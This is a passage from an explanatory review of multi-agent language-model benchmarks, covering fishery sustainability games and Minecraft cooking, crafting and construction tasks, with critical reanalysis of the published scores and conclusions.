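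In the original experiments, all the agents ran on the same model, though the newcomer had different instructions. Curvo and colleagues mixed DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o-mini. Groups with four DeepSeek-V3 agents always survived, groups with three survived one run in three, and groups with one or two collapsed almost immediately. GPT-4o-mini agents reduced their catches after talking to stronger agents, but this could help only if enough fish were left after the first month.

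Agreeing on a limit doesn't help if the limit is too high. In one conversation, after a GPT-4o-mini agent had caught 20 tons, a DeepSeek-V3 agent proposed that everyone take 10 from then on. If the other four had taken 10 each, the lake would have been down to 80 tons, with a sustainable limit of 8 each. If all five then took 10, the stock would fall from 80 to 60 to 20 tons and run out in the fourth month, after each agent had caught 36 tons on average. Groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted 3.7 months and gained 32 tons per agent. These figures are close to what such a mistake would produce, but they don't prove it was the cause. The four DeepSeek-V3 agents may have succeeded with the same kind of partner because they took less when the lake needed to recover.

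### Friends and enemies

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested how relationships stated in the prompt affect groups of three or five agents. For example, a prompt might give John and Kate an attitude score of 1 towards each other, meaning affection, and both a score of −1 towards Jack, meaning hostility. Other prompts described how much the agents trusted or influenced each other.

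The researchers combined the GovSim metrics into one score out of 100. With three GPT-4.1 agents, the score was more than 80 points higher when all relationships were positive than when all were negative. Ten of the 12 combinations of model and relationship type showed a clear difference in the same direction. Hostility probably accounts for most of GPT-4.1's difference, because positive relationships barely changed its score in five-agent groups compared with a prompt that didn't mention relationships. Even describing all relationships as neutral usually lowered three-agent scores.

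The prompt also told agents to consider these relationships in every decision. The experiment shows that instructions can undo a capable model's restraint. But an agent that empties the lake among enemies may be following its assigned role, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would treat a real rival.

### Newer models and reasoning

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harder fishery. Each agent needs 7 tons a month and permanently leaves the game if its catch and savings don't cover this. A group can therefore fail by fishing too cautiously. GPT-4o's agents in the 2024 fishery caught only about 6 tons a month on average, which is less than agents need in this version.

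When the lake could always hold 100 tons, 52.5% of groups lasted 12 months without anyone starving. In another version, agents could propose laws as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote, and the share rose to 75%. The difference was significant on its own (p = .035) but not after correction for the study's six comparisons. These results can't be compared directly with the 2024 scores because the rules differ too much. The eight models also don't include the strongest current ones.

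In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can sustain a catch of only 28 tons a month, enough for four agents. A group without savings has to lose a member. Only one of the 40 groups with law-making lasted 12 months without anyone starving. Agents often proposed laws to expel someone but rarely passed them. Rehm put one such law to repeated votes. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent who would have to leave immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later and the preview named nobody.

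Extended reasoning before proposals and decisions raised the number of successful groups in Rehm's fishery from one to 11, all of which had expelled at least one member. Giving groups a shared reserve of 100 tons instead also produced 11 successes, and ten of those groups kept all five agents. Reasoning may not make models more cooperative in general. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that in an earlier study, SanctSim, reasoning models were more likely to leave others to contribute to a public good and to punish those who didn't.

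## MineCollab's cooking, crafting and construction tasks in Minecraft

In MineCollab, one agent may hold the dye and another the wool for a single block of pink wool, whereas GovSim's agents all do the same job and need only restraint from each other. White, Nottingham and colleagues (2025) introduced MineCollab and its platform, MINDcraft, in *Collaborating Action by Action*. They conclude that the main bottleneck for language-model agents in MineCollab's tasks is communicating efficiently in natural language, but their tables support this less clearly than the conclusion suggests.

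In MineCollab, teams of two to five agents cook a meal, craft an item or follow a blueprint to build a structure from Minecraft's cubic blocks.

### Control through language

White and colleagues describe their environment as "controllable in language", which means that the model writes text and software turns it into movement. Suppose an agent wants to give four oak logs to a player called Randy. A human player would walk over to Randy using the keyboard and mouse, select the logs and drop them. A programmer using Mineflayer, an existing code library for Minecraft, would write code for each of these steps. In MINDcraft, the model writes one line:

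`!givePlayer("randy", "oak_log", 4)`

The platform has 47 such commands, including ones for collecting blocks, crafting an item, cooking food in a furnace and walking to a set of coordinates. If no command fits, the model can write JavaScript instead. As in DuoCook, the agents don't have to plan each step of a walk, so the scores barely measure how well they make split-second adjustments to a partner.

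Agents control their characters through language, using commands that an agent playing alone could mostly use too. To talk to another agent, an agent uses a command that starts a conversation, and only two agents can be in a conversation at once. A program called the conversation manager slows the conversation while one of them is carrying out an action and pauses it while both are.

Agents get most of their information about the world through commands, which they use to check what they are carrying, list nearby blocks or find out what they could craft. No command lists another agent's inventory, so agents have to ask each other what they have. All this information arrives as text, so the main scores don't depend on reading images, which is part of the difficulty in DuoCook. White and colleagues tried adding images and saw little effect, but they didn't test this rigorously.

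The prompt also contains instructions for the commands, examples of how to use them in similar situations, and a summary of earlier events that the model rewrites every 15 steps. The researchers included this help because they wanted the scores to depend on collaboration rather than on whether a model knows the details of the software.

### Cooking a meal

The agents start on a farm with crops, animals, a furnace and a chest of harder-to-find ingredients. They have to make all the dishes on a list and, in the ordinary version, put them all in one agent's inventory.

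In one recorded game, Andy and Jill had to make a cooked rabbit and a mushroom stew. Jill had the rabbit and was waiting for Andy to bring her a red mushroom. When he said he had given it to her, she tried to make the stew and got an error that listed the ingredients as a red mushroom, a brown mushroom and a bowl. According to her summary of earlier events, she already had a brown mushroom, but apparently she didn't. She searched the area, picked one up, made the stew and gave both dishes to Andy.

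The partners needed each other for the red mushroom and the final handover, but Jill solved the problem of the missing brown mushroom on her own. A less capable model might have failed at that step even with a perfect partner.

In another game, three agents had to make bread, a baked potato and a cake. Their coordination failed when they lost track of who was carrying the sugar cane for the cake. Bob had already taken it, but Andy thought Jill was collecting it and asked her for it. Jill told Andy that he had it himself, so he went looking for more. There was none left nearby, and the team scored zero.

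The "Hell's Kitchen" variant splits the recipes between the agents. For example, the agent that has to bake a cake may have only the recipe for a baked potato, while its partner has the cake recipe. They have to explain the recipes to each other, much as Bob has to tell Alice what to prepare in Collab-Overcooked.

### Crafting an item

The simplest crafting tasks need only one handover. *MineCollab & Running tasks*, the project's documentation, gives the example of making pink wool. One agent starts with pink dye and the other with black wool. They have 300 seconds for one to give its material to the other, who crafts the pink wool.

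In one recorded game, crafting a carrot on a stick, which is made from a carrot and a fishing rod, took a little more work. Andy gave Jill a carrot, then made a fishing rod and gave her that too. Jill tried to craft the item too early and got an error. She then checked her inventory, found both parts and tried again.

Other items require several steps, because the agents have to make some of the parts first. The researchers can also hide the crafting plan, which lists all the steps and materials, from one of the agents. In one such game, agents named Jill and Andy were making a compass, which needs four iron ingots. Jill had the plan, but Andy didn't understand from her messages how many ingots they needed. He thought two were enough and failed to craft the compass.

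In another game, Andy knew the plan for a campfire and had the sticks, while Jill had the coal. Andy mentioned her coal but never asked her to hand it over. Jill, who couldn't see the plan, thought they needed charcoal as well, and the two went looking for materials they didn't need.

### Building from a blueprint

In the construction tasks, the agents share a blueprint but have different materials and tools. If a building has a stone base and a wooden roof, for example, one agent can work with stone and the other with wood.

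An agent can request a list of the blocks still missing from one level of the building, with their materials and coordinates, such as terracotta at (155, −59, −168). It places a block and requests the list again. Two agents could make a lot of progress this way without saying much, because each can see what remains to be done. They still have to divide the work according to their materials and avoid damaging what is already there. In one recorded failure, an agent laid the foundation of a church and the others destroyed it.

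White and colleagues describe the construction score both as a measure based on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the result into the blueprint, and as the percentage of the blueprint's blocks that are in place. These can differ because only an edit distance would normally penalise extra blocks in the wrong places.

### The main results

The test set has 90 cooking tasks, 100 crafting tasks and 30 construction tasks. The last row of the table is for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that the researchers trained further on recorded games.

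| Model | Cooking | Crafting | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3-8B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Construction scores can't be compared directly with cooking and crafting scores, because cooking and crafting are pass or fail while construction gives partial credit. A team that makes three of four dishes gets zero, but a team that correctly places three quarters of the blocks gets about 0.75. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.36 in construction means its buildings were about a third complete on average, and it may not have finished any of them.

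The leaderboard on White and colleagues' project page nevertheless averages the cooking, crafting and construction scores into one score, which is 0.49 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The cooking score of 0.63 listed for Llama 3.3-70B is probably a misprint, because the model's listed average of 0.24 requires a cooking score of 0.36.

The paper reports that models do better at cooking than at crafting or construction. In the games collected for training, construction averaged 111.5 steps, almost four times as many as cooking (29.7), while crafting averaged 19.2. The extra steps could explain much of construction's difficulty, even if the models' training data were equally useful for both tasks. The paper, however, describes the number of steps as comparable across tasks and suggests that the training data is more useful for cooking.

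The explanation works better for the difference between cooking and crafting, because most models do worse at crafting even though it takes fewer steps. The fine-tuned model, however, did better at crafting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 80% of each in a breakdown of 30 cooking tasks and 25 crafting tasks, apparently all with two agents. Its overall advantage in cooking may therefore come mostly from tasks with larger teams.

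### What fine-tuning changed

To produce training data, the researchers had Llama 3.3-70B play a separate set of tasks. They kept the successful cooking and crafting games and the best quarter of the construction games. They then trained the 8B model to imitate the moves and messages in these games, using a separate dataset for each kind of task.

Fine-tuning raised the 8B model's success rate in crafting from almost zero to 0.28, above both GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B, the model it learned from. This was possible because it imitated only the games that went well, and Llama 3.3-70B had succeeded in 158 of 1,645 crafting games. In construction, the fine-tuned model matched Llama 3.3-70B but remained well behind GPT-4o.

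A small model can therefore gain a lot from a modest number of good examples. It may have learned better habits of sharing and asking, but also how to use the commands and how to approach a typical Minecraft task. The scores don't separate these effects. Testing the fine-tuned model alone, with all the materials, would show how much of the gain doesn't depend on having a partner.

MineCollab's training and test tasks have different target items so that a model can't simply memorise a plan. However, one of the published dataset examples is a game involving mushroom stew, which is on the list of test dishes. It isn't clear whether this game was part of the training data.

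### Larger buildings and larger teams

The researchers varied the number of materials and the number of rooms in the construction tasks, with three levels of each. The table shows the average construction scores.

| Blueprint | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest materials | 37% | 37% | 21% |
| Medium | 28% | 34% | 20% |
| Most materials | 27% | 38% | 14% |
| Fewest rooms | 36% | 39% | 22% |
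| Medium | 29% | 30% | 23% |
| Most rooms | 27% | 39% | 13% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B scored about 7 to 10 points lower on the most complex buildings than on the simplest, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally well on both. White and colleagues saw agents undo earlier work more often when they had more to remember. The time limit may also matter, because a team that places blocks at a steady rate completes a smaller share of a larger building, although the researchers allowed five extra minutes for each level of room complexity.

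All of these games had two agents, because larger construction teams would have cost too much to run with the commercial models. The scores therefore measure how the models cope with harder buildings, but not with larger teams. The effect of adding materials doesn't reflect individual skill alone, since the two agents also have more to divide between them.

When the researchers increased the team from two agents to five in cooking and crafting, success fell from as much as 90% to less than 30%. They argue that more agents should in principle make the tasks easier, because each has the same amount of work or less. But two agents may make the same stew, use up the milk needed for the only cake, or need the furnace at the same time.

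Part of the fall from 90% to 30% could come from meals with more dishes. The published examples suggest that larger teams tend to have more dishes to make, and one missing dish means a score of zero. If a team had the same independent chance of completing each dish and completed 90% of its two-dish meals, it would complete 0.9^(5/2), or about 77%, of its five-dish meals. So if the 90% and the 30% refer to the same model, most of the fall must have another cause.

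The cause could be the models' poor coordination, but the platform also makes coordination harder for larger teams. Agents in MINDcraft talk only in pairs, so an agent has to tell each teammate separately who has the sugar cane. Two agents form one pair, while five form ten pairs that might need to talk. Testing a version with group chat would show how much of the drop comes from this restriction.

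### Is communication the main bottleneck?

The main evidence for the conclusion about communication comes from hiding the crafting plans and recipes. When agents have to communicate detailed plans, performance drops by as much as 15% according to the paper's abstract, but by more than 15% according to the main text. *Blocks, Bots, and Bottlenecks*, a later version of the study, also gives a drop of up to 15%.

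The table below converts the published percentages into numbers of successful games. The paper doesn't state how many cooking tasks each group contains, but the percentages fit groups of 12, 12 and 6.

| Tasks | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3-70B | Fine-tuned 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting, full plan (14 tasks) | 5 | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| Crafting, partial plan (11) | 3 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Cooking, all recipes available (12) | 7 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
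| Cooking, one agent without recipes (12) | 7 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Cooking, both agents without full recipes (6) | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The table doesn't support White and colleagues' claim that having to communicate a plan makes all models worse at both crafting and cooking. In crafting, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with a partial plan, but the other two models did slightly better. In cooking, GPT-4o had its highest success rate, 83%, when neither agent had all the recipes.

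The samples are also very small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate in crafting fell from 86% to 73%, but at the higher rate it would have succeeded in only one or two more of the 11 games. A Fisher exact test, which suits small samples, gives p = 0.62, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The partial-plan tasks may also involve harder items.

The combined results for the four models are somewhat steadier. In crafting, they succeeded in 50% of games with the full plan and 45% with a partial one. In cooking, they succeeded in 60% of games with all the recipes and 49% without all of them. Hiding information probably lowers success rates, especially in cooking, but the effect is modest and differs a lot between models.

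However, hiding a recipe doesn't necessarily force an agent to ask for it. Minecraft is popular enough that a language model may already know how to make bread in it. The agent can also try to make something and read the error. When Jill lacked an ingredient for the mushroom stew, the error listed everything she needed. If the same thing happens in games with hidden recipes, an agent can learn the ingredients without talking to anyone. The experiment might therefore underestimate how badly the models communicate when they have to.

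GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B each failed nine of the 14 crafting tasks in which both agents could see the full plan, so a failure to explain the plan can't be the reason. The agents still had to tell each other what they were carrying and hand it over, so other communication problems may have been the cause, but they may also have misunderstood the plan or the game.

The recorded failures include both kinds of problem. In one game, two agents, Andy and Jill, were making a bookshelf from six planks and three books. They had three books between them, but when Andy asked the game for a plan, it listed what he would need based only on his own inventory. Although the agents had already told each other what they had, they didn't realise that they could combine their materials, and went off to collect wood and sugar cane.

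In another bookshelf game, Andy tried to give Jill four planks and two books, but she received only the books. Andy then tried to craft the bookshelf himself, found that he no longer had any books and decided to ask for them back. The problem arose partly because the agents hadn't settled who would do the crafting and partly because the planks failed to transfer. In a third game, Andy gave Jill gold nuggets for a golden carrot, and she returned three so that they would both have some.

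The researchers also removed parts of the prompt to see how much each contributed to Llama 3.3-70B's crafting score.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 36% |
| Without the summary of earlier events | 12% |
| Without examples | 12% |
| Without communication | 0% |

The zero shows that the agents needed to communicate, as the researchers intended when they split up the materials. It doesn't show that poor communication caused the failures in the normal games, because removing anything essential would make the agents fail, even if it had been working well. Removing the examples or the summary also reduced the team's successes by two thirds, and both support individual play as well as teamwork.

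A better test would compare the same tasks under three conditions: one agent with all the materials, two agents under joint control, and two separate agents. A drop in performance from the first condition to the second would suggest trouble with handovers and scheduling. A further drop with separate agents would come from having to communicate and predict each other's actions. The published tables don't include the first two conditions. They show that communication sometimes fails, but not that it is the main bottleneck.

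### Evidence from later studies

The leaderboard still lists only the five models from the original study, all now several generations old. According to the project's documentation, the software has changed a lot since then, and researchers who want to reproduce the results should use a separate copy of the code. Newer team benchmarks with crafting or construction, such as *AgentWorld* (2026), have their own tasks and scoring, so their results don't show how newer models would perform on MineCollab.

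*Gated Coordination for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration in Minecraft Game* (Jian, Li et al., 2026) retested MINDcraft's agents on construction tasks, using GPT-4o. The agents scored 31.1% on the standard tasks, almost the same as in the original study, and 21.5% on 200 new tasks that split up the materials and made some steps depend on a teammate. The researchers describe the standard tasks as requiring only weak collaboration because the agents start with enough resources, but in the original description no agent has everything it needs.

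The new study's main change was to make agents talk less. When an agent runs into a problem, such as a missing material, a set of rules and a scoring formula estimate whether asking for help is worth the interruption. If the answer is unclear, a language model decides. An agent that doesn't ask for help tries to craft, smelt or collect what it needs, or skips that part of the building for now. On the new tasks, the change reduced messages from 78 to 11 and raised the score from 21.5% to 32.8%.

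Jian and colleagues also found that, in 61% of the cases where the original agents asked for help on these tasks, they could have solved the problem alone. This supports part of the earlier conclusion, since the agents communicated inefficiently. But here they mostly talked when they didn't need to, while in the experiments with hidden plans they failed to explain something a partner needed to know. MINDcraft's own prompt may be partly responsible, because it instructs agents to start a conversation as soon as they join the world.

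Sending fewer messages accounts for only part of the improvement, because the new agents also had a different kind of memory, a fixed message format and an automatic routine for finding missing materials. Comparing two versions of the system isolates the effect of fewer messages somewhat better. With only the simple rules, agents sent 51 messages and scored 27.5%. Adding the scoring formula cut the messages to 14 and raised the score to 31.4%.

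Newer models also make many mistakes when they build alone. *MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) used MINDcraft to give single agents 723 building tasks, such as constructing an arch bridge. GPT-5 mini met all the requirements in 40% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro in 38% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 27%. Two people with graduate degrees in construction engineering managed about 90% on a sample of 25 tasks.

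These percentages aren't comparable with MineCollab's construction scores, because a building counts only if it meets every requirement. The instructions also leave much of the design to the agent, whereas MineCollab lists the coordinates of each block. Lee and colleagues point out that the main difficulty in MineCollab is therefore carrying out the plan, not interpreting the instructions. Still, their agents failed most of the tasks even though they had no partner to misunderstand or get in the way. A low construction score in MineCollab could also come largely from the difficulty of building in Minecraft.

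## Other benchmarks built on crafting and construction

In MineCollab, agents depend on each other because each starts with only some of the materials or recipes. Other benchmarks create this dependence by giving agents different abilities, requiring them to act at the same moment, or assigning more work than one agent can finish in time. Several also test how well one agent does alone, which the published MineCollab results don't show.

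### Two earlier designs

In MindCraft, which Cristian-Paul Bara, Sky CH-Wang and Joyce Chai introduced in 2021, pairs of people play Minecraft, and each player knows only part of the recipe for the material they have to make. (MindCraft is a different project from MINDcraft, the platform behind MineCollab.) During the game, players answer questions about what their partner knows, for example whether the partner can make a certain block. The AI model being tested has to predict these answers and doesn't play itself. MindCraft therefore tests beliefs about a partner directly instead of inferring them from a team's success.

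*VillagerAgent* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced VillagerBench, a set of Minecraft tasks with 100 construction tasks, 100 "farm-to-table" cooking tasks and 25 escape rooms. Builders receive a written blueprint and chests of materials. Cooks have to find, harvest or hunt the ingredients for a cake or a rabbit stew. In an escape room, two agents may have to press switches in different places at the same time to open a door. In PillagerBench, a later benchmark, teams compete against each other.

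The main score for a building is the share of the blueprint's blocks that are in place:

completion = |P ∩ B| / |B|

P is the set of blocks the team placed and B is the set in the blueprint. A block counts only if it also faces the right way. If the blueprint has 40 blocks and the team places 30 of them correctly, the score is 75%, even if the team also leaves ten blocks where they don't belong.

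A second score, the view hit rate, does penalise visible extra blocks. It compares the building with the blueprint from several viewpoints, dividing the number of blocks the two views share by the number that appear in either. If a view should show 20 blocks but shows 15 of them and five extra ones, the score is 15/25, or 60%.

For a meal, the team earns points for each raw material it obtains and each useful action it performs:

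completion = Σ points for materials + Σ points for actions

A team that has a carrot and a cooked rabbit but never makes the stew gets some credit, whereas it would get none in MineCollab.

VillagerBench also measures how evenly the agents share the work, but the printed formula can't have produced the published figures. The formula rescales the agents' working times so that the least busy agent is at 0 and the busiest at 1, then subtracts their standard deviation from 1. With two agents, any difference in working time gives a score of 50%, but the published averages for pairs go up to 96%.

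GPT-4 did best of the three models tested. With two agents, its average completion was 36% in construction, 74% in cooking and 73% in the escape rooms. A central planner divided the work and the agents didn't talk to each other, so these scores are weak evidence of how well independent agents would coordinate.

Many of the buildings may not need a team either. A single agent completed the simplest one every time. On a harder building, completion was 35% with one agent, 42% with two, 47% with four and 30% with eight. Making agents depend on each other had a larger effect than changing the number of agents. On one rabbit stew task, teams of three averaged 57% when every agent could cook, mine and attack animals, but 37% when each agent had only one of these abilities.

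### Alem

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduced Alem, a benchmark in which three agents gather materials, craft tools, trade, build and fight monsters in a world of square tiles. The program generates a new map for each game and chooses which trees, ores, building sites and monsters involve teamwork.

In a synchronous task, two or three agents have to act on the same target in the same step. Some of these tasks fail if an agent tries them alone, while others can be done by one agent but earn a bonus if more agents join in. In a handover task, one agent starts the job and another has to finish it within a few steps. Agents can also depend on each other over much longer periods, for example when one collects the wood for a pickaxe that another later uses to mine stone.

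Each agent has a speciality: the forager is good at finding food and water, the miner at crafting pickaxes and the warrior at crafting swords. A specialist always succeeds at these jobs, while the others succeed with probability 1 − α. A higher α makes coordination harder, and it rises from 0.3 on Easy to 0.6 on Medium and 0.9 on Hard. A warrior on Hard therefore has a one in ten chance of crafting a pickaxe. The time allowed for a handover also shrinks, from 9–17 steps on Easy to 3–6 on Hard, and more tasks need all three agents. Researchers can thus make coordination harder without changing the map or the number of joint tasks.

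Each achievement counts once per game, whichever agent unlocks it. Ordinary achievements, such as collecting iron, are worth up to 217 points, and joint ones up to 159. The total score is

total = (217 × ordinary score + 159 × coordination score) / 376

The 13 language models averaged about 6% of the maximum on every difficulty level. The table shows some of the results on Hard, where all three agents in a language-model team ran on the same model.

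| Team | Ordinary score | Coordination score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.6% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Agents trained for a billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Script that sees the whole game | 7.3% | 17.0% | 11.4% |
| Three people | 24.4% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

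The average of 6% is better than it looks, because the maximum score includes achievements on all nine levels of the world. The human score of 22% comes from a single game that three of the researchers played and stopped after 455 of the 10,000 steps allowed. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no training on Alem but matched agents that had trained on it for a billion steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 both date from early 2026, so newer models may do better.

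Alem is more informative than a benchmark with only a success rate because it reports two scores. GPT-5.4 had the second-highest ordinary score but did worse on joint tasks than some much smaller models, so it was competent at the game but not good at coordinating. But the scores aren't fully independent, because a team can't mine diamonds together until it has the right pickaxe.

Alem's difficulty setting doesn't yet reveal much about most language models. The scores of the trained agents and the script fell as coordination became harder, but the models' average barely changed. Tessera and colleagues suggest that most models coordinate too unreliably for the setting to affect their scores.

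The researchers also compared a Gemma agent playing alone with a Gemma team in the same world. On Hard, the ordinary score was 12.8% for the single agent and 7.3% for the team. They conclude that the multi-agent part of the game adds its own difficulty. But another of their experiments suggests that part of the drop may come from the team spending time on joint tasks, rather than from a failure to coordinate. When they withheld the rules and hints about joint tasks, the team's ordinary score was 10.1% and its coordination score was 0.7%. With the rules and hints, the scores were 7.3% and 8.8%.

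Preventing the agents from talking mainly affected the joint tasks. Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, while its ordinary score fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%. Gemma's coordination score fell from 8.8% to 3.8%, and its ordinary score rose slightly. MineCollab has only one score, which fell to zero without communication, so the effect on teamwork can't be separated from other effects.

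Teams that combined different models also coordinated less well. All six mixed teams had lower coordination scores than the average their models achieved with copies of themselves, with a mean gap of 3.3 percentage points. Scores varied with the models' roles too. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0% on joint tasks with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% with Gemini as the miner, compared with an expected 11.9%. These differences are rough estimates because most of the mixed teams played only ten games and one played 20.

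### TickingCollabBench

TickingCollabBench can keep the game running while the models generate their responses, whereas Alem waits for every agent to choose an action. *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 634 versions of three tasks. Agents have to build a shelter before a flood or avalanche arrives, mine blocks that soon vanish, or defeat a boss that keeps summoning helpers.

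The agents have complementary skills. In a shelter task with approaching lava, for example, one agent may see far but walk slowly, while another moves fast but sees only nearby things. Some carry pickaxes for stone and others carry axes for wood. Wood is available but would burn, so the slow agent can look for stone and tell a faster one with a pickaxe where to find it.

Yi and colleagues measure how much a task requires collaboration by comparing the total work with what the best single agent could do in the time available:

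N = minₐ (Σ workloadₖ / speedₐₖ) / time limit

Here k stands for a type of work, such as mining stone, and speedₐₖ is how fast agent a does it. Suppose a team has 100 seconds to mine 60 blocks of stone and 40 of wood. If the best agent needs 1.5 seconds per stone block and 1 second per wood block, it would take 130 seconds, so N = 1.3. If N is above 1, no agent can finish alone, even if walking and planning took no time. N averages 1.11 for the shelter tasks, 1.42 for mining and 1.39 for the boss.

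A task with a high N needs more than one worker, but those workers may not have to adjust to each other. Two agents could meet the mining target in the example by working separately, one on stone and the other on wood. They need to coordinate mainly when they might go for the same block or when one has seen something the other needs.

The researchers tested the agents with the game paused while the models generated their responses, and also in real time. They also compared one planner, which received every agent's observations and directed the whole team, with separate agents that negotiated by message. The table shows success rates for GPT-5.1. The script in the last column had information that the models lacked, such as the type and speed of the approaching disaster.

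| Task | One planner, paused | One planner, real time | Separate agents, paused | Separate agents, real time | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a shelter | 42% | 15% | 24% | 2% | 91% |
| Mine vanishing blocks | 62% | 5% | 54% | 0% | 80% |
| Defeat a boss | 28% | 6% | 40% | 3% | 59% |

The real-time results mostly reflect slow model responses. A call to the model took about 20 seconds, while the average time before an irreversible failure was 44 seconds in the shelter tasks, 33 in mining and 25 in the boss fights. A team could often make only one or two decisions in that time.

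The paused results are better evidence about coordination. GPT-5.1 did better at building shelters and mining with a single planner, but better against the boss with separate agents. Separate agents lose time even when the game is paused for thinking, because an agent that proposes a plan may spend several steps waiting for replies. The single planner also sees what every agent sees, so its advantage on the first two tasks comes partly from having more information.

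Even the script failed 41% of the boss fights. The program that filtered out impossible tasks used approximate calculations, so some remaining tasks may be impossible or nearly so. A model's success rate is therefore easier to interpret when compared with the script's rate than with 100%.

Larger teams did better at mining and fighting but tended to do worse at building shelters. Every agent has to survive, so a larger team needs a larger shelter. The filter requires at least (H + 1) blocks per agent for a disaster H blocks high. With lava two blocks high, four agents need at least 12 blocks and eight need at least 24.

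### AgentWorld

AgentWorld has 100 tasks written by people and 100 variants, set in an online role-playing game. Each task involves 3 to 20 agents with different skills, starting places and belongings. In each round, every agent takes one action, such as harvesting a resource, crafting an item or sending a message. Each task has a limit of 25 to 55 rounds.

In one task, three agents have to make a magic staff from five sticks and a bead. The lumberjack can cut logs, the woodworker can turn one log into four sticks, and the wizard has the bead. The agents have to work out that they need two logs and get the materials to whoever will craft the staff. They succeed if any of them has a staff at the end.

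The paper, *AgentWorld*, also introduces a process metric called Causal Collaboration Effectiveness, which is the share of the team's actions that helped it succeed. A language model, GPT-4.1, acts as the judge:

1. It identifies the action or actions that directly achieved the goal, such as crafting the staff.
2. It goes back one round and selects the actions that helped make an already selected action possible. These can include messages and walking to the right place.
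3. It repeats this for each earlier round until it reaches the start of the game.

If C is the set of selected actions and T is the set of all actions by all agents, the score is

CCE = |C| / |T|

In one successful game, the lumberjack gave logs to the woodworker in round 2 and to the wizard in round 4. The judge traced the finished staff back through 12 of the team's 27 actions, giving a score of 44%.

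Failed tasks score zero, and the table shows how much this affects the averages. DeepSeek's figure for completed tasks is its overall score divided by its success rate.

| Model | Tasks completed | CCE, all tasks | CCE, completed tasks | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.320 | 0.609 | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.294 | 0.653 | 26.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.206 | 0.571 | 44.1 |
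| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.125 | about 0.63 | 7.5 |

Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, scored only 0.320 mainly because it failed 48% of the tasks. When it succeeded, about 61% of its actions contributed to completing the task. The paper instead concludes from the overall score that less than a third of even the best model's actions contributed. The models also differ much less on completed tasks than their overall scores suggest, so the ranking mostly reflects their success rates.

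The judge seems fairly reliable. A person who checked 84 of its decisions agreed with 82% of them, and two other judge models ranked the four models in the same order. However, the judge has instructions to include actions that helped only a little, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

The score also measures useful work rather than collaboration. An agent that cuts its own wood and uses it gets as much credit as one that passes the wood to a partner. If one agent does all the useful work while two others wander around, the score is about a third, but it could be the same if all three were useful a third of the time. Calculating the share separately for each agent, as the researchers also propose, would distinguish these cases. The process metric from Biswas and colleagues avoids the problem by counting only links between different players.

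The researchers also tested Gemini 3 Flash under other conditions. Most of the percentages are multiples of 1/35, so these tests appear to use a set of 35 tasks on which the normal team succeeded 54% of the time. Without messages, the success rate was 23%. When one agent observed all the messages and coordinated the team, the rate was 60%. Without the documents that give recipes and locations, it was 29%, so the score also depends heavily on what agents know about the game.

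A single agent with all the roles and belongings completed 29% of the tasks. The other 71% don't necessarily require coordination. Each agent takes only one action per round, so a team of ten can take ten times as many actions before the limit. A fairer comparison would give the single agent as many actions as the whole team.

### What crafting and construction add

In Overcooked-AI, the dispensers never run out and every soup starts from the same ingredients. Crafting has longer chains of prerequisites. To make a diamond pickaxe in Alem, a team needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron and an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. It also needs a special forge, where two agents have to craft the diamond pickaxe in the same step. A team that loses its miner early may never reach this test of joint action, so a low score can come from a failure hundreds of steps earlier.

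Crafting also makes agents trade, and they have to agree on exactly what they are trading. In one AgentWorld game, an agent reported that it had handed over 12 gold ore, but the items were gold nuggets and the smith needed ore. Trading also takes time. In Alem, an agent can give a teammate only one unit per action, so a builder who starts with nothing needs 15 gifts to get the ten wood and five stone for a shelter. GPT-5.4's teams traded more than Gemini's but did much worse on joint tasks, so more trading doesn't necessarily mean better teamwork.

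In construction tasks, agents work on a shared object, so one agent's mistake can damage it for everyone, whereas a wrong ingredient in an Overcooked-style kitchen usually spoils only one dish. In TickingCollabBench, for example, if an agent adds wood to a shelter meant to keep out lava, the wood can catch fire and endanger the whole team.

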